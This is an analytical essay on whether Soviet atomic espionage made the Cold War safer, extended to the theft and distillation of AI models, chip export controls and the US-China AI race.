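Without espionage, the first Soviet test would probably have come between August 1950 and August 1951. Americans would then have argued about the hydrogen bomb during the Korean War, when Oppenheimer's side would have had even less chance of winning. The American hydrogen bomb might have come a year or two later. The Soviets were also working on one and made it a high priority at about the same time as the Americans, so a race was likely anyway.

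The Korean War persuaded Truman to pay for rearmament, so the spies could have made the arms race much larger only by helping to cause the war. If there was a one in ten chance that their help led to the war, the chance that it led to rearmament was at most one in ten, since another crisis might have had a similar effect. The early Soviet bomb therefore most probably brought the arms race forward without making it much bigger.

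## Did ending the monopoly early make the Cold War safer or more dangerous?

Ending the monopoly a year or two early probably had little effect on the overall danger of the Cold War. It made another American use of the bomb slightly less likely and a war in Korea slightly more likely. It also made the Soviet Union a nuclear power while the American arsenal was still fairly small, so a war between the two countries soon afterwards would have killed fewer people than one a few years later.

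### Three positions

Theodore Hall and his defenders think the early Soviet bomb stopped the United States from using its own. In a statement printed in The Spokesman-Review, Hall said he had worried about an American monopoly "if there should be a postwar depression". He apparently expected an economic crisis to make America more dangerous. No depression came, so that danger never arose, though there were others.

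Later writers go further and argue that the spying may have prevented a nuclear war. ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) introduces a book by the journalist David Lindorff with a subtitle that calls Hall the spy "Who May Have Saved the World". According to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*, the United States had serious plans in the late 1940s to attack the Soviet Union with the hundreds of bombs it would have by 1951, and the early Soviet test thwarted those plans. The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*, a review of a book about Fuchs, gives Fuchs some credit for the Cold War ending in stalemate. The reviewer admits that nobody can know whether a lone nuclear power would have used the bomb more.

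The evidence doesn't support the claim about thwarted plans. The plans were for fighting a war if one began, and the Joint Chiefs approved one of them, Offtackle, more than three months after the Soviet test.

General Groves supports Hall's side better, even though he had once suggested attacking Soviet research facilities to keep the monopoly. In a 1961 passage that the Federation of American Scientists reprints, he wrote that the threat of "one-sided atomic war" would pass only when each great power had "a full atomic arsenal". But this is an argument for nuclear parity, which the Soviet Union took many more years to reach. Robert Serber, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, rejected Hall's fear altogether. "People who had these fears did not understand America," he told the Federation.

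Judge Kaufman took the opposite view, that the early Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin. Haynes and Klehr make a more careful version of this argument about Korea. The early bomb also started the arms race sooner, which Hall's defenders partly concede. The Nation says he expected the standoff to end in a ban on nuclear weapons, like those on germ and chemical weapons, but a costly arms race followed instead.

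Hall and Kaufman could both be right, since a Soviet bomb might make Washington more careful and Moscow less careful. Rodric Braithwaite thinks neither effect mattered much, writing in History Today that a gain of six months to two years "seems insignificant" beside a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the Soviet Union would never have built a bomb without espionage. But a gain that short could still matter, because the two years after August 1949 included the most dangerous part of the Korean War.

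### If the Soviet bomb had come later

The table shows what the monopoly would have covered if it had lasted longer. Holloway estimated that without espionage the Soviets would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952. The bottom row assumes a longer delay, which matches the CIA's forecast of mid-1953 and falls within the two to five years that Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who wrote a book about Hall, think the spies saved.

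| First Soviet test | US bombs that year | Total yield, megatons | Crises within the monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1949 (actual) | 170 | 4 | Iran, the Turkish Straits, the Berlin blockade |
| August 1951 | 438 | 35 | Also the invasion of South Korea and China's entry into the war |
| August 1952 | 841 | 50 | Also the first year of truce talks in Korea |
| August 1953 | 1,169 | 73 | The whole Korean War |

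These figures assume that the American arsenal would have grown as it actually did. Without the Soviet test in 1949, it might have grown more slowly, though officials were already planning to expand it before they learned of the test.

The table also leaves out how well the Americans could have used their bombs. Nuclear superiority depends on delivery, targeting and posture as well as on the number of weapons, according to a Carnegie Endowment article (2023). In June 1950, the United States had more than 260 aircraft that could drop atomic bombs on Soviet targets, but all of them were based in the United States, according to *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988). Planners thought they would need three months to bomb Moscow into submission. By 1953 the Americans also had jet bombers, more overseas bases, and aircraft carriers that could take nuclear weapons. The usable American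 lead therefore grew faster than the official counts suggest.

Stalin had a few bombs by the time of the Korean War but could hardly reach the United States with them. American intelligence thought he would have to send bombers on one-way flights or smuggle bombs into harbours on merchant ships. Truman had far more bombs, but he had to consider what the Soviet Union might do to American allies.

If the first Soviet test had come in August 1951, Truman would have faced the Chinese attack in Korea knowing that no other country could retaliate with atomic weapons. Bombing Manchurian airfields would have looked less risky. Stalin could still have responded with conventional bombing, with his army in Germany, or by giving China more help. He might also have refused to approve the invasion of South Korea, in which case Truman would have had no war in which to use his greater advantage.

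If the Soviet Union had first tested a bomb in 1952, the Americans would have had another year of monopoly while they negotiated a truce in Korea. They could have threatened China with over 800 bombs, although Truman's government preferred hints to open threats, even when it thought the hints were working.

A delay until August 1953 is much less likely, but Hall's fear looks most reasonable in that case. Eisenhower took office that January with over a thousand bombs, and his government believed nuclear weapons ought to be usable. The United States had also set off its first hydrogen explosion in November 1952. But Stalin died in March 1953, so the first Soviet bomb would have gone to successors who seemed keener to reduce tension.

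On any of these dates, the Soviet Union would still have had to pass through the dangerous years between its first bomb and a secure second-strike capability. During those years the stronger side may still hope to destroy the weaker side's bombs on the ground, and the weaker side may fear losing them unless it uses them first. A later Soviet test would have delayed this period until American forces were much larger. The United States had 438 bombs two years after the actual test, and would have had about 1,169 two years after a test in 1951.

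American estimates of the death toll rose from at most 2.7 million in the Harmon Report to 60 million in the Pentagon's estimate of February 1955. The estimates cover different areas, but most of the increase came from more and bigger bombs. So if a war was going to break out during the transition, an early transition was better. This is a stronger argument for ending the monopoly early than the one Hall gave.

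If the Soviet Union had built its first bomb later, it might have gone from that bomb to an arsenal faster. In late 1949 it was producing enough plutonium for a bomb about every two months. If the bomb design had been two years late but the plutonium had arrived on time, Soviet engineers would have had material for about a dozen bombs waiting, and could have gone from no bombs to a small arsenal within months. If the plutonium had been late too, they would have had no such reserve.

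### Did the Soviet bomb restrain the Americans in Korea?

The Korean War is the best test of Hall's claim. The Americans never used an atomic bomb there, though they had hundreds, were fighting enemies who had none, and at times were losing badly.

On the evening of 25 June 1950, when Truman first met his advisers about the Korean War, he asked the Air Force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, whether American planes could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said they could, but only with atomic bombs. Truman ordered plans for such an attack in case the Soviet Union joined the war, and nobody in the room objected.

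In July, with American troops retreating, Truman approved sending B-29s to Britain and then ten more to Guam. Unlike the bombers he had sent to Britain in 1948, these could carry atomic bombs. They took all the bomb parts except the nuclear cores, which stayed in the United States. One of the ten crashed soon after taking off from California, killing the man who was to command the strike force.

On 30 November, after Chinese troops had driven back the United Nations forces, Truman told reporters that using the bomb had always been under "active consideration". He added that the commander in the field would be in charge of its use. The White House tried to explain the remark away, but the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, announced that he was flying to Washington.

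The remark was more alarming than the policy. Dingman finds that Truman and his senior advisers never seriously considered using the bomb in the following weeks. The Joint Chiefs advised telling Attlee that the United States had "no intention" of using it in Korea except to protect an evacuation or prevent a "major military disaster".

The most serious step came in April 1951, when Truman decided to send bombers across the Pacific with complete atomic weapons. No American president had sent complete bombs abroad since 1945. On April 6 Truman told Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that enemy planes were parked wingtip to wingtip on Manchurian airfields and that Soviet submarines had gathered at Vladivostok. He feared an air attack on the troops in Korea while the submarines cut them off from Japan. Dean arranged to transfer nine bombs to the Air Force.

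Truman told Dean that he did not want to waste the bombs on Korea itself and would consult a committee before using any. The bombs stopped at Guam instead of going on to Okinawa as planned. General Matthew Ridgway, who had just replaced Douglas MacArthur as commander in Korea, received limited authority to order atomic strikes if the enemy launched a major air attack from outside the peninsula. No such attack came, and the bombs returned to the United States in late June.

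Dingman suspects that Truman also had a domestic motive. Truman was about to dismiss MacArthur, who wanted a wider war, and needed the Joint Chiefs' support. Sending the bombs helped persuade them that he was not being soft. He also described the situation to Dean as considerably worse than the intelligence reports did.

The Americans had many reasons for not using the bomb in Korea. In November 1950, State Department officials thought that using it would split the United Nations, reduce respect for the United States in Asia, and perhaps start a war with China. Army planners seem to have doubted that bombs exploding in the air would do much against small groups of soldiers. General LeMay, whose crews would have dropped the bombs, opposed using them. A Pentagon study had already argued that the bomb was more useful as a deterrent than it would be if it were dropped in Korea and achieved little.

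Fear of Soviet retaliation was also one of the reasons the United States did not use atomic weapons in the Korean War. On 20 May 1953, when the National Security Council discussed a plan that included atomic strikes on China, Eisenhower worried that the Soviet Union might attack Japan in return. According to Dingman, the same worry had restrained Truman. But Dingman gives the other reasons much more weight in his account of the December 1950 crisis, when the use of atomic weapons seemed most likely.

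The fear that attacking China or the Soviet Union would put Japan at risk also did not depend entirely on the Soviet bomb. Soviet aircraft with ordinary bombs could have hit the Japanese ports and airfields that supplied the war, and the submarines that worried Truman in April 1951 could have attacked without atomic weapons. An atomic attack would have been far worse, so the Soviet bomb must have strengthened the fear.

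Some officials saw the Soviet bomb as a reason to act sooner. In January 1951 Walter Bedell Smith of the CIA told the National Security Council that the United States would do best to use its nuclear superiority before the Soviet stockpile grew large enough for Moscow to risk an atomic war. Nobody disagreed. Stuart Symington called the bomb America's "political ace" at the same time, but Dean Acheson answered that threatening to use it would "frighten our allies to death" without worrying the Soviets.

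Truman's conduct before and after August 1949 is hard to reconcile with Hall's claim. If the Soviet bomb had been his main reason for restraint, he should have been bolder while the United States still had the monopoly. Instead he went further after it ended. He sent ordinary bombers to Britain in 1948, incomplete atomic bombs to Britain and Guam in 1950, and complete ones to the Pacific in 1951. He had more bombs by then, and American soldiers were dying in Korea, so this comparison does not prove that the Soviet bomb had no effect, but it suggests that the effect was modest.

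Eisenhower's conduct supports the same conclusion. Dingman finds that his government was milder than Truman's, although his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, later said that a nuclear threat had ended the Korean War. When Dulles met the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, in May 1953, he said only that if the talks failed, the United States would probably make a stronger military effort, which might spread the fighting. The Joint Chiefs' plan for using atomic weapons needed a year of preparation, and General Lawton Collins, the Army's chief of staff, had attached so many conditions to the plan that it was almost useless in Korea.

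At a guess, a continuing monopoly would have made the United States about five percentage points more likely to use atomic weapons in Korea or China. Someone who thinks the fear for Japan mattered more than the surviving records show could reasonably choose a larger figure.

### Explaining a war that did not happen

In *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, the historian Francis Gavin calls explaining why something did not happen a "methodological nightmare". Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, but we would expect that whether the Soviet bomb deterred the Americans or they would have held back anyway.

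Gavin adds that nuclear weapons themselves caused the worst crises of the Cold War. Without them, for instance, there could have been no Cuban missile crisis in 1962. This is a good objection to the idea that the bomb kept the peace, but it is little help in judging the effect of the spies, because the Soviet Union would have had the bomb well before 1962 without their help.

Political scientists have tried to get around the problem by comparing many pairs of countries. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that war was more likely when only one country in a pair had nuclear weapons and much less likely when both did, though nuclear pairs took more risks in smaller disputes. This would support Hall. But *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015), using what Bell and Miller considered better methods, found that two nuclear states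 were not significantly less likely to fight a war, whereas earlier work had implied that they were 2.7 million times less likely. It also found more low-level conflict, but not more war, when only one side had the bomb. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) reports that pairs of nuclear states are more likely to fight indirectly, which resembles what happened in Korea. These studies cannot settle whether the spies made the world safer. There are very few pairs of nuclear states, and moving the first Soviet test from 1949 to 1951 would change the status of the American-Soviet pair for only two years. Classifying countries only by whether they have the bomb also puts the Soviet Union of 1949, which had just used up its one bomb in a test, in the same category as the Soviet Union of 1980.

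Disputing the work of researchers who used statistics, Gavin (2014) pointed out in *What We Do, and Why it Matters* that such data miss the crises leaders avoided because they feared nuclear weapons. He was also less interested in average crises than in the rare ones that could have ended in catastrophe. For both reasons, asking what Truman and his advisers feared is more useful here than counting wars, but their records have gaps too. Dingman, for example, found no detailed record of why Truman sent the bombers to Guam and had to infer his motives.

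### Weighing the risks

The rough calculation in the table shows how hard it is to tell whether ending the monopoly early did more good or harm. It uses guessed probabilities to compare the actual Soviet test in August 1949 with a hypothetical one in August 1951.

| Effect of the earlier Soviet bomb | Probability | Deaths if it happened | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents an American attack on the Soviet Union during the extra two years of monopoly | 3% at most | 2.7 million | Up to 80,000 fewer |
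| Prevents American atomic use in Korea or China | 5% | 210,000 | About 10,000 fewer |
| Makes a Soviet-American war soon after the first Soviet test less destructive | 1% | 8 million instead of 23 million | 150,000 fewer |
| Causes a Korean war that would not otherwise have happened | 10% | 2 to 3 million | 200,000 to 300,000 more |

The figure of 210,000 is the combined toll of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The 8 and 23 million are for a war two years after the first Soviet test, in 1951 or 1953. They assume that the likely toll grew steadily from 2.7 million in 1949 to 60 million in early 1955, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year:

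war in 1951: 2.7 × 1.7² ≈ 8 million

war in 1953: 2.7 × 1.7⁴ ≈ 23 million

On these numbers, the early bomb prevented up to 240,000 expected deaths and caused 200,000 to 300,000, so the two effects roughly cancel. The result depends heavily on the chance of a Soviet-American war during the transition. If that chance was 2 per cent, the expected deaths prevented rise to 390,000 and the early bomb made the world safer. If it was half a per cent, they fall to 165,000 and the early bomb made the world more dangerous. Nobody can estimate such a small probability precisely enough to rule out either result.

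The table also omits the many deaths a Soviet-American war would have caused in Western Europe, and what would have followed if the United States had used atomic bombs in Korea. Leaders have since become very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but that reluctance might never have developed if armies had treated them as ordinary weapons in 1950. Counting these effects would somewhat strengthen Hall's side.

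Braithwaite's view that ending the monopoly early changed little is still the most likely to be right. The top two rows add up to at most an 8 per cent chance that the early bomb prevented an American atomic attack. Without the spies' help, there is perhaps a 20 per cent chance that Stalin would not have approved the invasion of June 1950. If these chances are independent, the probability that neither outcome would have been different is 0.92 × 0.8, or about 74 per cent.

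So the spies probably did not save the world from an American atomic attack (about 90 per cent confidence). Whether they made the Cold War safer on balance is much less certain. It is slightly more likely than not that they did (perhaps 55 per cent), given the small arsenals of the early transition and the omissions from the table.

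## What would a rival gain from a leaked AI model that Stalin did not gain from bomb secrets?

A rival that stole the weights of a leading AI model could probably run it within weeks or months. Stalin's engineers had the American bomb design in 1945 and needed four more years to build a bomb from it. But the rival could run only as many copies of the model as it had chips for, and the theft would lose much of its value once the original developer trained a better model. As of late 2026, there is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading American model. The US government instead accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models, which transfers less than stealing the weights would.

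### What each kind of leak transfers

The table compares a stolen bomb design with the three kinds of AI leakage. The right-hand column is judgement, because nobody has measured how long the gains last.

| What leaks | What the rival must still supply | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | Uranium, reactors, extraction plants and years of work | Decades |
| Model weights | Chips to run the model, and engineers to adapt it to them | Until the leader has a clearly better model, perhaps a year |
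| Training methods | Chips for training as well as running, data and skilled staff | Longer than weights, if the methods also work for later models |
| Outputs for distillation | A good model of its own, chips, and access to the stronger model | Until the leader's next release, when the rival has to collect again |

A model's weights are a finished product. The file can take up terabytes, but *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that copying it would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access. Fuchs and Hall mostly stole the work of Los Alamos, which took only 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. Someone who steals weights also gets the equivalent of the project's expensive plants, because the weights are the result of all the computing used in training. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest systems used for training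 have more than 100,000 AI chips and cost billions of dollars.

A rival that stole a model's weights would still have to steal or reconstruct the code that specifies how they fit together, because the weights are useless without it. If the rival uses Chinese chips, its engineers also have to cope with software that Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. All of this is much easier than building a reactor. The rival can then retrain the model for its own purposes, including to remove its safeguards, and the original developer cannot cut off access.

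Stolen weights lose their value faster than a stolen bomb design. The Nagasaki design was four years old when the Soviets tested their copy, and it could still have destroyed a city, because a bomb doesn't have to be better than newer bombs to work. An AI model's usefulness often does depend on how it compares with newer models. For example, a rival that uses stolen weights to search American software for security flaws gains little if the developer's next model has already found those flaws and engineers have fixed them. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold each year since 2010, so the next model may come soon. But some dangerous uses don't depend on being ahead, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better one appears.

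A rival that steals methods still has to pay for the training, and it may miss the tacit knowledge behind them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* considers whether spy agencies could get this knowledge by bringing their agents home, but notes that Moscow did not fully trust those who returned, such as Koval and Seborer, and made limited use of them. An AI company can offer someone a job. By one measure that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, so Chinese companies may be able to gain some of this knowledge legally by hiring them.

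### How distillation works in practice

To distill another company's model, a rival needs a model of its own to train. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's model o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve Qwen2.5-72B, a model the Chinese company Alibaba had already built. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

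Distillation appeals to companies that are short of chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team can have an American model answer a difficult question once, then train its own model on the answer. But distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and companies that use it still need advanced computing power. It works better for putting selected skills into a smaller model that costs less to run.

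The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation also requires querying the model, so a rival can't use it to copy models that a developer keeps for internal use.

Distillation trains a student model, which has its own weights, only to imitate a teacher model's answers, so AI Frontiers is misleading when it describes the process as partly reconstructing the teacher's weights. But AI Frontiers also reports that researchers have extracted parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries, so a determined user can sometimes get part of a model as well as its answers.

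### The record up to late 2026

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made a broader accusation than Anthropic had made in February. In a joint advisory, they said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly hid behind resellers and a grey market of proxies, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money.

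The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. For example, they say Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train its Kimi K2 model and from Claude Fable 5 to train the next one, Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot needed data from a newer American model to improve its own.

Parts of the advisory look careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The advisory might be referring to later versions of DeepSeek's models, which would explain the order of the releases but not the mid-2025 date.

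China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless and without legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to "self-reliance and independent advancement", according to *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (China Daily, 2026). *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports a counter-accusation that Beijing had made in July.

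These replies were general. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the Foreign Ministry did not dispute any of the charges against particular companies, and that none of the companies was publicly known to have done so either. But that was only two days after the advisory, and Chen and Li object that the agencies had offered no evidence to rebut. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers had made a similar complaint in July about the American claims over Kimi K3.

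Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI has since accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation too, but OpenAI competes with Moonshot. The papers that Reuters found are better evidence because in them Chinese researchers describe their own work. They show that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, but the Shanghai project used thousands of examples, far fewer than the millions of exchanges that the agencies allege.

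Whether any of this is theft depends on how the companies did it. A developer may lawfully distil its own models, or someone else's with permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, so a company that trains on them without permission breaches their terms. Using false accounts to get round a ban is worse and may be fraud. Espionage means taking secret files by breaking into a computer or recruiting an insider. Fuchs was a spy in this sense, but the agencies mainly accuse the six companies of breaching terms of use.

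Xiao, however, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, calls the legal status of distillation ambiguous and says American firms have used similar methods among themselves. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the collecting could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments.

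People who know the industry also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of tokens doesn't measure how much distillation helped, just as the 10,000 pages that the atomic spies collected don't measure how much time they saved. Distillation could be the largest part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because a company needs good engineers and data to build a student model capable enough to benefit.

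The agencies advise American developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect a distiller, to make the answers less useful for training. Moscow could guard against a planted bomb design by comparing Fuchs's reports with Hall's, and Chinese companies can similarly compare several American models' answers to the same question. The agencies say these companies already test answers for signs of tampering.

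The publicly known cases therefore involve distillation. Theft of leading weights is possible, but no case is publicly known. This is only mildly reassuring, since a successful thief would have no reason to announce it. RAND has proposed five levels of security for AI developers. The highest is meant to hold off state organisations that, according to AI Frontiers, can have 1,000 or more people and spend years on one operation.

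### Are chips like fissile material?

Chips are the nearest counterpart to fissile material because a thief can't get them by copying a file. The Western allies tried to slow the Soviet bomb by buying up uranium, and the United States now restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Assadi argues in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* that controls on materials and on information may reinforce each other. The uranium policy might have worked much better if spies had not helped the Soviets take the plutonium route. Similarly, a leaked model makes chip controls less effective, because the rival no longer needs chips to train it. Chip controls in turn limit how much the rival can do with the leaked model.

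But chips differ from plutonium in at least two ways. A rival with half as many chips can still run about half as many copies of a model, whereas half a critical mass of plutonium won't explode. Chips can also be reused, like the Hanford reactors that made the plutonium. A chip can run one model this year and another the next, while a bomb uses up its plutonium when it explodes.

Quality also matters more for chips than for plutonium. Soviet plutonium was as good as American plutonium, gram for gram, but Huawei's Ascend 910C chip has less than a third of the computing power of Nvidia's newer B200. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100 chip, and the 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100s and the B200 to about 2.5. Chips also become outdated within a few years, while plutonium-239 keeps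 for thousands.

The biggest difference may be that chips are for sale. No government would have sold Stalin plutonium, but Nvidia would sell chips to China if Washington allowed it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. A change in export policy could relieve China's chip shortage much faster than Soviet prospectors could find uranium.

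Without such a change, the shortage will probably last. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. One reason is that Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI, the research group behind these estimates, expects this gap to narrow, with Nvidia having 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia will also get more computing power out of each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

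These forecasts could turn out as wrong as the CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb, which relied on old uranium surveys. Epoch AI at least uses recent satellite pictures. At Horinger in Inner Mongolia, Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on Huawei's buildings, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out how many chips that power would support. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000.

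This makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It is roughly two years behind the largest sites. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has doubled every seven months since.

The 7 per cent figure compares two sites, not two countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes about 75 per cent of the performance in its worldwide dataset to the United States and 15 per cent to China, which would give China a fifth of the American total. The dataset ends in early 2025 and omits many systems. Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's doesn't measure the national gap either, because Nvidia sells to many countries and China also has Nvidia chips.

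China can build quickly once it has the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running in June 2025, 20 months later. The Soviet Union took almost three years from Stalin's decree of August 1945 to start its production reactor. But Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, fewer than the largest American site had in early 2025.

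### Two states with the same weights

Suppose a leading state has 1,000,000 chips and its rival has 70,000, roughly the ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger. The rival steals the weights of the leader's best model, and each running copy needs ten chips. Apart from the ratio, these numbers are invented. If both states use all their chips to run the model, the leader can run 100,000 copies and the rival can run 7,000.

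How much the difference matters depends on the job. Let f be the rival's computing power as a fraction of the leader's, and let a measure how much extra copies help. Then:

rival's output ÷ leader's output = f^a

If a is 1, doubling the number of copies doubles the output. If a is 0.5, the copies partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling the output takes four times as many. For some jobs a is effectively 0, because both states already have more copies than the job needs. The table gives the rival's output as a percentage of the leader's, first with 7 per cent of the leader's chips and then with 20 per cent, which is closer to the national ratio in early 2025.

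| Job | Rival with 7% of the chips | Rival with 20% of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into one company's network, if 2,000 copies are enough (a = 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Research in which copies partly duplicate each other (a = 0.5) | 26% | 45% |
| Writing software for a whole economy (a = 1) | 7% | 20% |

So stolen weights would do little for the rival's economy but could make the rival as dangerous as the leader in a narrow field. Atomic bombs are like the jobs in the top row, since Stalin thought even a few could destroy Moscow. But the rival would become this dangerous soon after the theft, while Stalin had to wait for his plutonium.

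The two states stop being equal when the leader trains its next model. If the leader uses half its chips for six months, the training takes:

500,000 chips × 6 months = 3 million chip-months

A rival with 70,000 chips would need about 43 months to do the same amount of computing, and it could not run any copies of the stolen model in the meantime. With 200,000 chips it would need 15 months. These times assume that its methods are as good as the leader's. If its methods were worse and it needed twice as much computing for the same result, a rival with 70,000 chips would take 86 months. Stealing the leader's methods would save it 43 of those months, and stealing the new weights as well would save it the other 43.

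### Does espionage matter less if progress comes from scale?

According to the scaling hypothesis, developers already have the techniques they need for AI that would transform the world, and only have to make their models large enough. Assadi thinks spying will matter less if this is true. The leader would then be ahead because of its hardware and willingness to spend, and there would probably be no idea to steal as valuable as the implosion design.

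Assadi allows that spies could still pass on useful ideas about what data to use or how to assemble enough computing power. Even people who believe in scaling admit that copying a large system takes a lot of "tweaking and special sauce".

The argument is right that scale makes stolen ideas less valuable, but it doesn't apply to stolen weights. The more progress depends on scale, the more computing goes into each set of weights, and the more computing a thief saves by copying them. In the example above, the new weights took 3 million chip-months to produce. If progress came mainly from ideas that took little computing to apply, a rival could learn those ideas, train its own model, and have much less need to steal the weights.

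A rival with few chips can also run only a few copies of a stolen model, and the leader's next model will soon be better. To keep up, the rival would have to steal repeatedly. Once Fuchs had handed over the bomb design, he could lose touch with Moscow for nearly two years without delaying the Soviet bomb. A spy at an AI developer would have to keep his access from one model to the next, which would give the developer more chances to catch him.

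## What do writers on AI conclude from the atomic precedent?

Writers on AI disagree about whether leaks would ease the rivalry between the United States and China, and few base their answer on the atomic spies. Those who think leaks would make racing less attractive argue mainly from AI developers' weak security. The one long study that starts from the Manhattan Project concludes that spying would probably make AI more dangerous. Other writers cite the 1940s to warn that a state close to an AI monopoly might provoke an attack.

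### The case that leaks calm the rivalry

How hard a government races depends on how much better it is to win than to lose. Let W be the value of winning a lead that lasts, L the value of losing to a rival whose lead lasts, and S the value of being level. If t is the chance that the loser soon steals the winner's model weights and draws level, then:

value of winning = (1 − t) × W + t × S

value of losing = (1 − t) × L + t × S

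difference = (1 − t) × (W − L)

Suppose W is 100, L is −100 and t is 0.8. The likelihood of theft then shrinks the difference between winning and losing from 200 to 40, so both governments have less reason to take risks to win. Better security lowers t and makes the race more intense. Supporters of security often overlook this drawback, though it doesn't prove that security is harmful on balance. The argument resembles Theodore Hall's about the bomb, but it doesn't depend on whether Hall was right.

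Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) develop the idea further in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. People who want to race for it treat the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with these payoffs and change them in two steps. Only the ranking of the payoffs is meant to matter.

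| What happens | Payoff if racing is right | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The aim of getting ahead in AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would be enough for that. A state might need AI at capability level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15, and theft makes such a gap hard to keep. In 2025 most observers placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 of RAND's five security levels, and a company can't reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes. A rival that can steal the weights may always catch up if it has the skill to use and improve them.

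The final column of payoffs supports restraint less than it appears to. Racing still never does worse than holding back, because both give 3 if the rival holds back, and racing gives 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also need their other argument, that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. But theft should change the bottom row too, because a state that can steal the winner's model is not left with nothing. If its payoff rises above 1, holding back becomes the better choice against a rival that races.

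In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in September 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that the risk of theft should weaken the case for moving fast but not decide the matter. She said the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its best models. She thought the best hope was that China would see little difference between those models and freely available ones and not bother to steal them. If the contest were purely about who had the most advanced model, she said, likely theft would make it "less beneficial to be racing to develop it first". But she added that compute would still limit what a thief could do with a stolen model.

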